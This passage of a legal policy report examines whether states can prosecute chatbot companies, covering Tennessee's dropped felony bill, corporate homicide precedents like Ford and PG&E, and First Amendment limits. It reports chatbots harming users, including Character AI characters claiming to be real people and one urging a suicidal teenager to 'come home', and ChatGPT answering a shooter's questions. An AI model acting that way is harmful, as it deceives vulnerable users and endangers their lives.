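Some websites nevertheless report that it is law, including AI Productivity in *Tennessee Makes AI Companion Training a Felony Under Two New Bills*. The mistake could spread through pages like BillTrack50's *TN SB1493*, which marks the bill as passed but gives an automated summary of the original text, including the felony and its starting date of 1 July 2026. TACIR, which has to carry out the act, writes that the bill "would have made" such training a felony and describes the enacted version as a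 request for a study.

### Why legislators dropped the felony

Neither sponsor appears to have explained the change publicly, so the reasons have to be inferred. The obvious reason is the bill's breadth. Even its few visible supporters seem to have wanted something narrower. Teaching Social Action's *AI Regulation Bill*, a student campaign page, demanded criminal penalties for people who program AI to encourage suicide or homicide, and protection from systems that simulate mental health professionals. The students' demands did not mention chatbots that act as friends or sound human.

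But breadth was apparently not the only problem, since legislators could have kept just the parts on suicide and homicide. They had also just rejected a narrower felony. The original version of a separate bill on "coercive suicide" covered AI systems that encouraged an imminent suicide attempt by someone who had told the system of their intent. According to LegiList's *SB 1815*, the system's owner would have been guilty if it knew, or reasonably should have known, that the system could do this and negligently gave the person access.

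The Senate removed that offence on 9 March and kept the one for people who encourage suicide. The bill later became Public Chapter 1098, according to the State of Tennessee's *2026 Tracked & Passed Legislation* (2026). The removal is good evidence that senators were wary of AI felonies in general, but it isn't conclusive, because some may have objected only to making negligence a felony.

Legislators seem to have been reluctant to regulate AI companies at all in 2026, whether through criminal or civil law. The CHAT Act also became a TACIR study, and SB 2171, which would have required AI developers to publish safety plans, did not pass. Of the four chatbot bills that TACIR lists from the session, only a limit on advertising became binding law.

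Outside pressure may have contributed. StateScoop reported that the sponsors of SB 2171 had narrowed it significantly after the White House gave its views. The trade group NetChoice also opposed that bill in its *Testimony In Opposition to Tennessee SB 2171* (2026), addressed to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 23 March, when SB 1493 was also on the committee's calendar. Neither the White House nor NetChoice is known to have lobbied against SB 1493. However, the White House's executive order against state AI laws makes an exception for child safety, and a felony that also covered companion chatbots for adults would have been difficult to fit within that exception.

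The most plausible explanation is that SB 1493 was too broad to pass as written, and that legislators already hesitant about AI rules preferred a study to writing a narrower crime. Cost is a less likely explanation. Tennessee's legislature has to budget for the extra imprisonment it expects a new felony to cause, and it held back the coercive suicide bill for budget reasons, but SB 1493 would probably have sent very few people to prison.

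### The ban on advertising AI as a therapist

The chatbot bill that did pass, SB 1580, became Public Chapter 647 and took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Ungovr, an online database of laws. It bars companies that develop or deploy an AI system from advertising it, or representing it to the public, as able to act as a qualified mental health professional. A violation is an unfair or deceptive practice under Tennessee's consumer protection law, not a felony.

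At a hearing in February, some senators asked whether the wording of even this modest bill might accidentally prohibit AI development or tools that help clinicians, according to Citizen Portal's automated summary, *Senate committee advances bill banning AI from advertising as a human therapist* (2026). Supporters assured them that the bill concerned only what companies tell consumers, and the committee approved it with nine votes in favour. SB 1493 would have given these senators far more reason to worry, because it deliberately restricted AI development.

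Under SB 1580, a company can still train and offer a chatbot that comforts people, as long as it does not market the chatbot as a therapist. It is less clear whether the law applies when the chatbot itself makes that claim. TACIR describes the law as a ban on a chatbot presenting itself to the public as a mental health professional, but the wording senators discussed in February restricted what the developer or deployer represents to the public. Under that wording, if a chatbot told a user that it was a licensed psychologist, the state might have to show that the company made the statement and that a private conversation counts as a representation to the public.

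### What the commission is studying

TACIR's researchers plan to work out how the risks of chatbots arise from the models and from the ways people use them, and which remedies would be effective and feasible. They intend to interview the bill's sponsors, AI companies, clinicians, teachers, prosecutors and officials from other states. Their definition of the problem includes dangerous information, delusions, emotional dependency and encouragement to hurt oneself or others, but not human-likeness as such. They could still recommend limits on human-like design if they conclude that it causes emotional dependency.

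The felony could return in some form. TACIR (2026) lists Senator Ken Yager as its chairman. He cosponsored SB 1493, according to PRIA's *Tennessee SB 1493*, and sponsored the failed bill on safety plans. But the commission can only make recommendations, so the legislature would have to pass a new bill.

The researchers planned to present a draft in the autumn of 2026 and a final report in January 2027. TACIR's *Commission Meetings* lists the next meeting for 17 December 2026, so the draft may appear then. A second study, which follows from the CHAT Act, will cover economic effects and the legal and constitutional limits on state regulation. TACIR (2026) plans to finish it in January 2028, so legislators may receive advice on what to restrict a year before they receive advice on those limits.

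## What happened when states prosecuted companies for deaths

No state appears to have prosecuted a chatbot company over a death, so the best evidence of what a prosecution could achieve comes from other industries. Indiana tried the Ford Motor Company for reckless homicide in 1980 and lost. In 2020, a California county charged the utility Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) with killing 84 people in a wildfire, and the company pleaded guilty.

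### Indiana's trial of Ford

On 10 August 1978 a van ran into the back of a 1973 Ford Pinto on a highway in northern Indiana. The car burst into flames, killing eighteen-year-old Judy Ulrich, her sister Lynn and their cousin Donna. The Pinto's fuel tank was just behind the rear bumper. Michael Cosentino, the local prosecutor, argued that Ford knew the tank was unsafe and sold the car anyway.

*Corporate Homicide* (Swigert and Farrell, 1980) reports that Indiana had made corporations criminally liable only in 1976. The grand jury heard that Ford's officials had predicted how many people would burn, and had estimated that repairing the car would cost more than settling the lawsuits. It treated this calculation as evidence of a crime, though such calculations were not new. *Corporate Homicide* quotes the sociologist Max Weber, who wrote in 1904 that a Chicago tram company found it cheaper to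 compensate about 400 people killed or crippled each year than to take precautions.

At the trial, Cosentino struggled to get his evidence before the jury. The judge, Harold Staffeldt, excluded Ford's tests on Pintos made before 1973 because the design had since changed. Epstein calls this ruling questionable in *Is Pinto a Criminal?*, though he thinks the state should never have brought the case. Staffeldt also said in open court that he had perhaps already let in too much evidence, enough to overturn a conviction on appeal. He then refused to admit several documents that Cosentino considered crucial, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors*.

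A chatbot prosecution could run into the same problem, because developers often replace their models. Florida's civil complaint quotes OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which may not be the model that answered Phoenix Ikner. A defence lawyer could argue that tests of one version prove little about another.

The parties also disputed causation. The prosecution claimed that the van was travelling only about fifteen miles per hour faster than the Pinto. Then a hospital orderly testified that Judy Ulrich had told him, shortly before she died, that she had stopped on the road to retrieve her fuel cap. If the Pinto was standing still, the van hit it much harder, and a better tank might also have ruptured.

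According to press reports reprinted in the Pulaski County Historical Society's *Ford Pinto Trial 45 Years Later* (2025), the jurors first voted eight to four for acquittal and deliberated for 26 hours before agreeing on it. Some said afterwards that they did not consider the Pinto safe but that the evidence was insufficient. The same reports put Cosentino's budget at $20,000. Ford reportedly paid its defence team more than $1 million, although the maximum fine was only $30,000. Newsweek attributed this spending to the risk that a conviction could have led to multi-million-dollar suits from other Pinto owners.

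Becker, Jipson and Bruce interviewed 22 participants and observers two decades after the case for *State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited* (2002). They concluded that the case had influenced corporate liability even though Ford was acquitted.

### PG&E's guilty pleas

The Camp Fire of November 2018 killed 85 people and destroyed most of the town of Paradise. It started when a worn, almost century-old metal hook failed on one of PG&E's transmission towers. Mike Ramsey, the district attorney of Butte County, charged the company with 84 counts of involuntary manslaughter and one of unlawfully starting a fire. He left out one death because he could not prove that PG&E had caused it, according to KPBS's *Profits Over Safety* (2020).

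Under California law, criminal negligence is enough for involuntary manslaughter, so Ramsey did not need to show that anyone at PG&E knew about that particular hook. The grand jury found that the company would have known if it had kept an inventory or inspected the line properly. PG&E's own records showed that its staff did know the line was in poor condition:

- In 2007 an engineer asked for $800,000 to replace a section of it, writing that "the probability of that failure is imminent".
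- Managers allocated $200,000, then cancelled the work in 2009, although the project manager feared that the towers would end up in the canyon below.
- In 2012 a tower collapsed and brought down four others. An engineer recommended inspecting the remaining towers, and nobody did.

PG&E pleaded guilty in June 2020, so no trial jury tested this evidence. IBEW 1245's *PG&E pleads guilty to arson manslaughter in Camp Fire* (2020), a statement from the union that represents PG&E's workers, argued that Ramsey would have had difficulty proving that poor maintenance caused the fire. The union was not neutral, since the grand jury had criticised the inspections. State investigators had confirmed that the company's equipment started the fire, but the guilty plea doesn't show whether a jury would have convicted.

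A federal jury had already convicted PG&E of six felonies in 2016, after a gas pipeline exploded in San Bruno and killed eight people. According to The Business Journal's *PG&E to plead guilty to lethal crimes in 2018 wildfires*, the offences included falsifying records. Much of the neglect behind the Camp Fire predated that conviction, but PG&E had been on probation for well over a year when the hook failed.

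### Which of this evidence a chatbot case would have

Ramsey had internal records, a known defect and a physical cause. Prosecutors of a chatbot company would probably have plenty of records, because a large developer keeps test results, incident reports and discussions about when to launch. The chat log also preserves the exact harmful words, while nobody had a comparable record of the collision in Indiana.

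Prosecutors would find it harder to prove that OpenAI knew of a defect than that PG&E did. PG&E's engineers had warned about one ageing power line, while OpenAI's published warnings are about a general tendency to answer dangerous questions.

Ford's recall office received warnings about the Pinto but did not recognise a pattern. Denny Gioia, who ran the office in the early 1970s, said in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Penn State's Denny Gioia and The Homicide Prosecution Of Ford Motor Company* that he was used to getting 25 to 50 reports before recommending a recall, and that his file on Pinto fires never grew large. He thinks the prosecution and the acquittal were both justified. A chatbot company would find it harder to argue that it had received too few reports, because it can search its conversations for similar failures instead of waiting for complaints.

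A chatbot case would lack a physical cause like the worn hook, which investigators could examine and identify as the source of the Paradise fire. No one had to decide to start that fire, whereas in Florida, Ikner's alleged decision to shoot comes between ChatGPT's answers and the deaths. Even in the Ford case, where the intervening person was only a careless van driver, jurors heard weeks of argument about whether a safer product would have made a difference. The Ford trial, which the state lost, is therefore the closer precedent for a homicide charge against a chatbot company.

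### How small the fines were

PG&E agreed to pay the maximum fine of $3.48 million, about $41,000 per death. The table compares the fines with annual revenue. Ford's revenue comes from CNN Money's *1980 Full list*, and PG&E's 2020 revenue comes from its *2021 Joint Annual Report to Shareholders* (2022). For OpenAI, the table uses annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put this at $50 billion in October, and EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported about the same figure for the end of November.

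| Case | Fine | Annual revenue | Time needed to earn the fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford, maximum if convicted | $30,000 | $43.5 billion | 22 seconds |
| PG&E, after its guilty pleas | $3.48 million | $18.5 billion | 1 hour 39 minutes |
| OpenAI, if convicted of two manslaughters in Florida | $20,000 | $50 billion | 13 seconds |
| OpenAI, if convicted of one offence under the GUARD Act | $250,000 | $50 billion | Under 3 minutes |

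The Florida figure assumes the ordinary $10,000 cap for second-degree felonies, which include manslaughter. If a court instead doubled the victims' losses and counted lost earnings of, say, $2 million for each of the two men killed at FSU, the fine would rise to $8 million, which OpenAI earns in less than an hour and a half. A fine of twice the company's gain might be much smaller, since OpenAI earned at most the price of a subscription from Ikner. For a larger fine on that basis, prosecutors would have to argue that the relevant gain came from launching an unsafe product to everyone.

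A fine of 1% of OpenAI's annual revenue would be $500 million, or 25,000 times the ordinary cap for two deaths. A company with large revenue can still lose money, but PG&E's fine would have been barely noticeable even in its accounts for 2020, when it lost $1.3 billion. PG&E's bankruptcy plan set aside $13.5 billion for wildfire victims' civil claims, almost 3,900 times the fine.

### Restitution, monitors and suspension

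Restitution requires an offender to repay victims for their losses. It can greatly exceed a fine, but a court must be able to identify a victim and a loss. New Hampshire's law and the GUARD Act do not require an injury, so an offender might have nobody to repay. In the Camp Fire case, the plea agreement also included up to $15 million to provide water to residents, according to KQED.

Probation and monitorship affected PG&E's behaviour more than the fine did. After the San Bruno conviction, a federal judge supervised the company for five years with an outside monitor's help. By June 2020 PG&E said it had spent more than $1 billion under the judge's orders on trimming 1.3 million trees and inspecting its equipment, according to KQED's *As PG&E Pleads Guilty to 84 Deaths in Camp Fire*. That is nearly 300 times the Camp Fire fine. In a 2021 securities filing, PG&E listed the outcome of the probation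 and monitorship, and the cost of complying, as risks to its business.

This supervision did not make the electricity grid safe. The Camp Fire happened during the probation, and PG&E's later accounts include costs from claims over fires in 2019 and 2020. Still, a monitor at a chatbot company could check that filters stayed on, read unpublished test results and ask why managers had overruled their testers. It might be difficult to find a monitor who understood the technology but did not depend on the industry for work.

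A court could not realistically have suspended PG&E's business, because 16 million people relied on it for power. Suspension is a more realistic threat to OpenAI, because ChatGPT's users could switch to a rival within minutes. The *Model Penal Code* allows a court to revoke a company's right to do business in a state only if the public interest requires it and the company's board or a senior manager purposely engaged in a persistent course of crime, so a single reckless product launch would not qualify.

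People who warn about such penalties usually cite the accounting firm Arthur Andersen. A jury convicted it of obstructing justice in 2002, and it had to stop auditing public companies. The firm had practically ceased to exist by 2005, when the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction because of faulty jury instructions. If a state suspended a chatbot before the company finished its appeals, winning later might be of little use to the company.

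### Charging executives

An executive cannot pass a prison sentence on to shareholders the way a company can pass on a fine as a business expense. Ramsey's office considered charging individuals at PG&E but decided it lacked the evidence. In Epstein's view, Ford could be guilty only if its engineers and officers were guilty too, and their good faith should have protected both them and the company.

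Federal food and drug law makes it easier to convict executives. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors had found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse, and the government had warned Park, who left the problem to his subordinates. The Court held that an executive is guilty if his position gave him the authority to prevent or promptly correct the violation and he failed to do so. Under this rule, which lawyers call the responsible corporate officer doctrine, an executive can escape liability by showing he was powerless to prevent the violation.

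Park's fine was $250. The doctrine applies mainly to minor offences under statutes that protect public health and do not require a guilty mind, and courts have been cautious about imposing prison sentences under it. In 2016 a federal appeals court upheld three-month sentences for two egg producers, Jack and Peter DeCoster, whose eggs had caused a salmonella outbreak, but the majority relied partly on evidence that the DeCosters had themselves been careless.

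*Park* would therefore not help Florida convict an OpenAI executive of manslaughter, which requires proof of that person's own culpable negligence. A legislature could write a similar rule into a chatbot statute, but while an executive can have a warehouse cleaned, nobody can guarantee that a model will never produce a harmful reply. The rule would work better if it covered duties that executives can carry out, such as testing a model before launch or repairing a filter after a warning.

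### Ohio's civil alternative

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 524* would allow the state to penalise chatbot companies without charging them with a crime. It would prohibit developing or deploying in Ohio an AI model that "encourages" users to harm themselves or others. The attorney general could sue for damages, a court order and civil penalties of up to $50,000 per violation, which would go to a fund for the 988 suicide crisis line. The state would not have to prove that anyone was hurt, and the bill does not specify a mental state, such as intent or negligence.

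The bill has two weaknesses. ChatGPT's answers to Ikner may not count as encouragement, because explaining how a gun works is not the same as urging someone to use it. Like the GUARD Act, the bill also doesn't specify how to count violations. If deploying a model is one violation, OpenAI could earn enough in 32 seconds to pay the maximum penalty. If each harmful conversation is a violation, ten thousand of them could cost $500 million, far more than any criminal fine in the table.

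An Ohio House committee held hearings on the bill in November 2025 and February 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 524*. The bill does not appear to have advanced since, and it will lapse unless the legislature passes it before the session ends on 31 December 2026.

### Whether criminal charges add anything

The best argument for prosecution is that it condemns the company publicly. In the Butte County courtroom, the judge read out the names of the dead, and PG&E's chief executive, Bill Johnson, answered "Guilty, your honor" to each one. This took more than 28 minutes, BTPM (2020) reported. Companies often settle civil suits without admitting anything, and many bereaved families want an admission as well as money. But condemnation does not always deter companies, and PG&E's earlier conviction had not prevented the neglect.

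Prosecutors also have stronger investigative powers. They can search offices without warning if a judge approves, and call witnesses before a grand jury. Ramsey's investigation took a year. But the advantage is limited, because a company has no constitutional right to withhold incriminating documents in a civil investigation either. Ohio's bill would let the attorney general subpoena both documents and witnesses. Representative Ron Ferguson, though he supports the bill, worried about how little evidence the attorney general would need to open an inquiry, according to Government Technology's *Ohio Lawmakers Seek Penalties When Chatbots Promote Self-Harm* (2025).

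Epstein argued in 1980 that civil fines were the better way to enforce car safety standards. The government would not have to prove recklessness and would face a lower standard of proof, and the company would avoid the "deep moral taint" of a criminal charge. He also thought the prosecution of Ford contradicted civil law, because civil courts expect manufacturers to weigh the cost of a safety measure against the injuries it would prevent. In his view, a state should not prosecute a company for a calculation that its civil courts encourage. He considered a manufacturer criminally reckless only if its own staff believed the product was unreasonably dangerous, or if it was too indifferent to find out.

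Much of this applies to chatbots, whose developers also have to accept some rate of failure. Epstein's objection that Ford had no fair notice of the standard would be stronger for them, since carmakers at least had federal safety rules to follow. But his test is too generous to a company that sincerely places a very low value on its users' lives.

Civil penalties that rise with the number of violations or with revenue would probably deter large companies better than the criminal fines now available. Prosecution makes most sense when a company understood a specific danger, could have fixed it and chose not to, because a civil penalty would reduce that choice to a business expense.

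### Whether prosecution discourages safety records

Ford's cost-benefit analysis helped persuade a grand jury to indict the company, and an engineer's request for money became evidence against PG&E. A chatbot company's lawyers might conclude that its staff should test less and write less down. That would be a serious loss, because developers need honest test reports to find and fix faults.

The worry is plausible, but neither prosecution provides evidence that companies reacted this way. Civil plaintiffs can also demand internal records and use them to win far more money, so companies would still have an incentive to keep quiet without criminal liability.

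A recklessness standard gives companies the strongest incentive not to look for dangers. Under the criminal negligence standard that applied to PG&E, the company's failure to look was part of the case against it. A legislature that preferred recklessness could separately require operators and developers to test their chatbots and keep the results, and punish those that destroyed or falsified them. It could also limit the use of a test report against a company that promptly fixed the reported fault.

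## When encouraging a crime is itself a crime

Indiana prosecuted Ford over a fuel tank and Butte County prosecuted PG&E over a power line, but a case against a chatbot company would be about words. The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most words from punishment, including many that praise or recommend crime. The exceptions are narrow, and judges developed them in cases about human speakers. Anyone applying them to a chatbot must therefore also ask whether its replies are speech and, if so, whose speech they are.

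### Advocating a crime and explaining how to commit one

Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader in Ohio, told a television crew at a rally that there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. A court convicted him under a 1919 state law against advocating violence as a means of political reform. In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating lawbreaking only if the speaker means to produce imminent lawless action and the words are likely to produce it. Ohio's law required neither, so it also covered people who merely taught that violence was justified.

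Few chatbot replies would meet this test. If a companion chatbot makes violence seem reasonable to a lonely man over several months, the crime is probably not imminent when he reads the messages. The FSU shooting was certainly imminent when ChatGPT gave Phoenix Ikner its last answer, about three minutes beforehand, but that answer explained how a gun works, which is not advocacy. The speaker must also intend the crime, and nobody has shown that anyone at OpenAI saw the conversation.

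Instructions for committing a crime raise a different issue. In 1993 James Perry murdered a Maryland woman, her disabled eight-year-old son and the boy's nurse. The woman's former husband had hired him. Perry had bought *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers, and followed much of its advice. The victims' relatives sued the publisher, Paladin Press, which argued that the First Amendment barred the suit. To get an early ruling on that argument, Paladin conceded that it had intended criminals to use the book to plan and carry out murders, and that it had assisted Perry.

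In *Rice v. Paladin* (1997), the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, let the suit proceed. The judges reasoned that *Brandenburg* protects abstract advocacy but not detailed instructions given to help a murderer, which aid the murder. They thought jurors could infer Paladin's intent from the book and its marketing even without the concession. But they warned that the First Amendment might sometimes protect a publisher who merely knew or could foresee that someone would misuse the information. Paladin settled before trial.

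Ikner's exchanges with ChatGPT resemble *Hit Man* more than Brandenburg's speech, because they consist of practical answers. They differ from the book in the evidence of intent. According to Just Security, jurors infer intent more readily when help is detailed, when it mainly benefits criminals and when a company has shaped its business around them. *Hit Man* fits that description closely. ChatGPT's answers were detailed, but OpenAI's business does not depend on criminals.

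A company has a strong defence if it treated criminals like any other customer. According to Just Security, the Justice Department charged FedEx in 2014 with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies despite repeated official warnings. FedEx had offered those pharmacies the same service as everyone else, and the department dropped the charges four days into the trial.

### Words that push someone towards suicide

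Suicide is not a crime in most of the United States, so encouraging it is not inciting or aiding a crime. States that want to punish such encouragement need another legal basis.

William Melchert-Dinkel, a Minnesota nurse, posed online as a suicidal young woman and made false suicide pacts with people he met. Two of them, a man in England and a student in Canada, killed themselves. Minnesota law made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist a suicide. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), the Minnesota Supreme Court struck out "advise" and "encourage" but kept "assist".

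The court accepted that the state had a compelling interest in preserving life. But "advise" and "encourage" could also cover people who told a friend, or argued in public, that suicide is sometimes justified. "Assist" was narrower because it required a direct link to the death. Speech alone could still count as assistance if it gave a particular person what they needed to carry out a suicide. At a new trial, a judge convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting the man's suicide, and an appeals court upheld that conviction.

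Minnesota later used the remaining part of the law against Final Exit Network, a right-to-die group. In 2015 a jury convicted the group of assisting a woman's suicide, and the judge fined it $30,000. An appeals court upheld the conviction the next year. The case shows that a corporation can be guilty of this offence largely because of what its people say. But volunteers had dealt with the woman directly, so prosecutors did not have to explain a message that no human had written.

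*Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019) seems at first to conflict with the Minnesota ruling. Michelle Carter, a seventeen-year-old in Massachusetts, sent her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, many messages pressing him to kill himself. When he lost his nerve, she told him over the phone to go through with it, and he died. A judge convicted her of involuntary manslaughter. The state's highest court upheld the verdict, holding that the First Amendment did not protect her because she committed the crime through her words. The court distinguished her conduct, which had overcome the will of a vulnerable person, from a compassionate conversation about the end of life.

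The two rulings can be reconciled. Minnesota had outlawed a kind of message, whether or not it had any effect. Massachusetts applied a general law against recklessly causing death, and had to prove that Carter's words had caused Roy's. The trial judge did not think her text messages were enough, because Roy had stopped of his own accord after receiving them. The judge relied on the phone call and on her failure to get help afterwards. The call was not recorded, so the state depended on what Carter later told a friend.

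Chat logs would fill that gap in a case against a chatbot company, but prosecutors would have a harder time proving the company's state of mind. Carter knew Roy, knew that he had tried to kill himself before, and knew what he was doing as they spoke. A company whose chatbot sent the same words might not know any of this about the user.

The Minnesota case is a problem for Ohio's bill, which relies on the word "encourages". Courts elsewhere do not have to follow that ruling, and they might be more willing to uphold a law limited to children, as New Hampshire's is. Still, legislators who want to cover suicide would be safer using "assist" than "encourage".

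### What "encourage" means, and the least a speaker must know

A court can also uphold a law that uses the word "encourage" by reading the word narrowly. Helaman Hansen took nearly $2 million from more than 450 immigrants by falsely promising that they could become US citizens if American adults adopted them. A jury convicted him under a federal law against encouraging or inducing a non-citizen to come to or stay in the country unlawfully. Read literally, that law might have covered a grandmother who told her grandson she hoped he would stay.

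In *United States v. Hansen* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law 7–2. The majority gave "encourages or induces" its long-standing technical meaning in criminal law, which is intentionally soliciting or facilitating a particular unlawful act. Under that reading, the law covered little protected speech.

A state could defend a chatbot offence in the same way, but the offence would then be much harder to prove. In *Hansen*, the Supreme Court read a requirement of intent into the law's verbs, even though the law mentioned only knowledge or reckless disregard of the fact that the immigrant's stay was unlawful. The GUARD Act's verbs, "solicits, induces, or coerces", are similar. If judges gave them their technical meaning, prosecutors would have to show that somebody intended a child to come to harm. The bill attributes the soliciting to the chatbot, so it raises the same question as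 New Hampshire's law of whether software can intend anything. A court might instead judge the words by their ordinary effect on a child, but then *Hansen* would give the bill less protection.

*Counterman v. Colorado* (2023) concerns threats. Billy Counterman sent hundreds of unwanted Facebook messages to a singer, Coles Whalen, who found them terrifying. Colorado convicted him of stalking without having to prove that he understood how the messages would seem to her. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It held that a state can punish someone for a threat only if it proves that the speaker was at least reckless about whether others would regard the words as threatening violence.

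The justices worried that people would stay silent for fear of misjudging how others might take their words. They chose recklessness as a compromise, because requiring intent would have made real threats too hard to punish. They added that incitement requires more than recklessness, because incitement is so close to ordinary political argument.

These rulings make strict liability the riskiest choice for Florida. An offence based on recklessness would be safer, but courts could still strike it down despite *Counterman*. Counterman knew what he had written, whereas a chatbot company may know only that its product sometimes produces dangerous messages. No court appears to have decided whether disregarding that general risk is enough for criminal liability.

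### The ruling in Garcia v. Character Technologies

All of this assumes that a chatbot's reply is speech. Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer III, is the best-known case on that point. In its order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida took her allegations as true, as judges must at that stage of a case.

Sewell was fourteen when he downloaded the Character AI app in April 2023. Its characters imitated human habits such as saying "Uhm", and many insisted that they were real people. He wrote in a journal that he felt he had fallen in love with one, based on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. He spent more time alone and gave up basketball. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone, but he found it five days later and asked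 the character what it would say if he could "come home" right then. The reply urged him to come home, and he killed himself moments later.

A prosecutor would find that last exchange hard to use under a law against encouraging suicide, because the words, taken alone, only invite a boy home. A jury would need to read the earlier conversations, which according to Garcia included remarks about suicide, and decide what the words meant in that context.

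Character Technologies, which runs the app, argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit. According to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, the company claimed that its chatbot's output was protected unless it fell into an exception such as incitement or obscenity. Judge Anne Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' right to receive speech. She compared the company to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had allowed to defend the rights of young men barred from buying its beer.

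But she was not convinced that the users were receiving speech. The company's lawyers had compared the characters to those in video games and to people on social media, but had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" (a large language model) were speech. Conway drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case about social media. Barrett thought that a company expresses its own view when it writes an algorithm to remove posts that take a particular position. She was less sure about a company that uses an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and lets the tool decide which posts count.

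In May 2025 Conway concluded that she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, points to the words "at this stage", which left Conway free to change her mind after seeing more evidence. Tech Justice Law Project, whose lawyers brought the suit, overstates the decision by describing it as a ruling that such output is not protected.

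She never had to decide, because the parties announced a settlement on 7 January 2026, on largely undisclosed terms, according to Rinkerman. She had refused in July 2025 to let the company appeal early, so no appeals court reviewed her reasoning.

Her distinction between design and content may be more useful to legislators. She allowed the product liability claims over defects in the app, such as the lack of age checks, but not over the ideas it expressed. She counted the characters' human mannerisms among the alleged design choices, although those mannerisms consist largely of words.

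### Does anyone speak through a chatbot?

Garcia's lawyers argued that speech requires a person who means to say something. They cited a case about Blackie, a talking cat, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. The judges in that case refused to consider Blackie's right to free speech because a cat is not a person.

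Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* offers a more technical version of the argument, based on a 2021 article by Emily Bender and three colleagues. They described a language model as a system that stitches together sequences of words according to probability, without reference to meaning. That description has become less convincing as models have become more capable, but the legal argument can be made without it, since even a very capable model is not a person with constitutional rights.

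One reply is that a chatbot's output can reflect the expressive choices of both its makers and its users, as EFF and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), another civil liberties group, argued in a brief in the Garcia case. This is convincing when a company gives its chatbot a political outlook or a personality, or when a novelist asks for a speech by a villain. It is much less convincing when a chatbot produces something its developer spent months trying to prevent, because the developer can hardly claim to have chosen to express it.

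A better reply is that the First Amendment also protects listeners, whether or not the speaker has rights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans return a card to the post office before they could receive communist propaganda from abroad. The Court protected the recipients without deciding whether the foreign senders had any rights. Chatbot users could claim the same protection.

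Without First Amendment protection for chatbot output, the government could control what people learn from software they use every day. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* quotes CDT's Becca Branum, who warned that a government could require chatbots to recognise only two genders. Barthold's *AI and the First Amendment* (2026) also argues that treating AI output as speech is better than letting officials decide what answers AI may give. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) and the free-speech group FIRE both criticised Conway's ruling. FIRE argued in a brief that the ruling broke with a long tradition of applying the First Amendment to new media.

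A listener's right to receive speech seems strong enough to protect most chatbot output, but it would not make every reply lawful. If a state may punish a person for soliciting a murder, a user has no obvious right to receive the same solicitation from a machine. That right matters most for broad laws, such as one against chatbots that express affection.

Prosecutors should also be careful about arguing that a chatbot's words are nobody's speech. To convict a company of encouraging a crime, the state has to treat the encouraging words as the company's, and it would be awkward to make the first argument to a judge and then the second to a jury. A prosecution for recklessly releasing a dangerous product avoids most of that awkwardness, because the crime is releasing the product.

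### Later rulings

No court appears to have settled the matter since Conway's order. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts her ruling with a Georgia state court's ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive speech. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself. His decision concerned whether parallel state cases would resolve all the claims, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

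The civil litigation over the FSU shooting may produce a more direct answer. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss a suit, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect the company. As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have ruled on that argument.

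A Minnesota law that took effect in August 2026 bans AI tools that make fake nude pictures of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. xAI sued, arguing that the law restricts speech because of its content and covers too much. The trial judge refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited about three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reported that an appeals court temporarily blocked it on 2 October. States should expect companies to challenge chatbot offences before anyone is charged, although a temporary order does not establish that AI output is speech.

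### Which statutes would probably survive

The table assumes that courts treat chatbot replies as speech. If they do not, states will have much more freedom.

| Wording of the offence | Outlook | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intentionally helping a particular person commit a crime | Safe | *Paladin* treats such help as aiding the crime, even if it consists of words |
| Intentionally inciting imminent violence that is likely to follow | Safe | It repeats the *Brandenburg* test |
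| Knowingly giving children sexually explicit material | Fairly safe | States have long had power to keep such material from children |
| Intentionally assisting a particular person's suicide | Fairly safe | Minnesota's highest court upheld this wording |
| Recklessly offering a chatbot that solicits suicide or violence by children | Uncertain | The verbs are narrow, but courts may require intent |
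| Offering a chatbot that "encourages" self-harm, with no mental state | Vulnerable | It could cover opinions and sympathetic conversation |
| Offering a chatbot that takes part in a crime, with strict liability | Vulnerable | A company could be guilty because of words it had no reason to expect |
| Training a chatbot to provide emotional support | Very vulnerable | Most of the speech it covers is lawful and often helpful |

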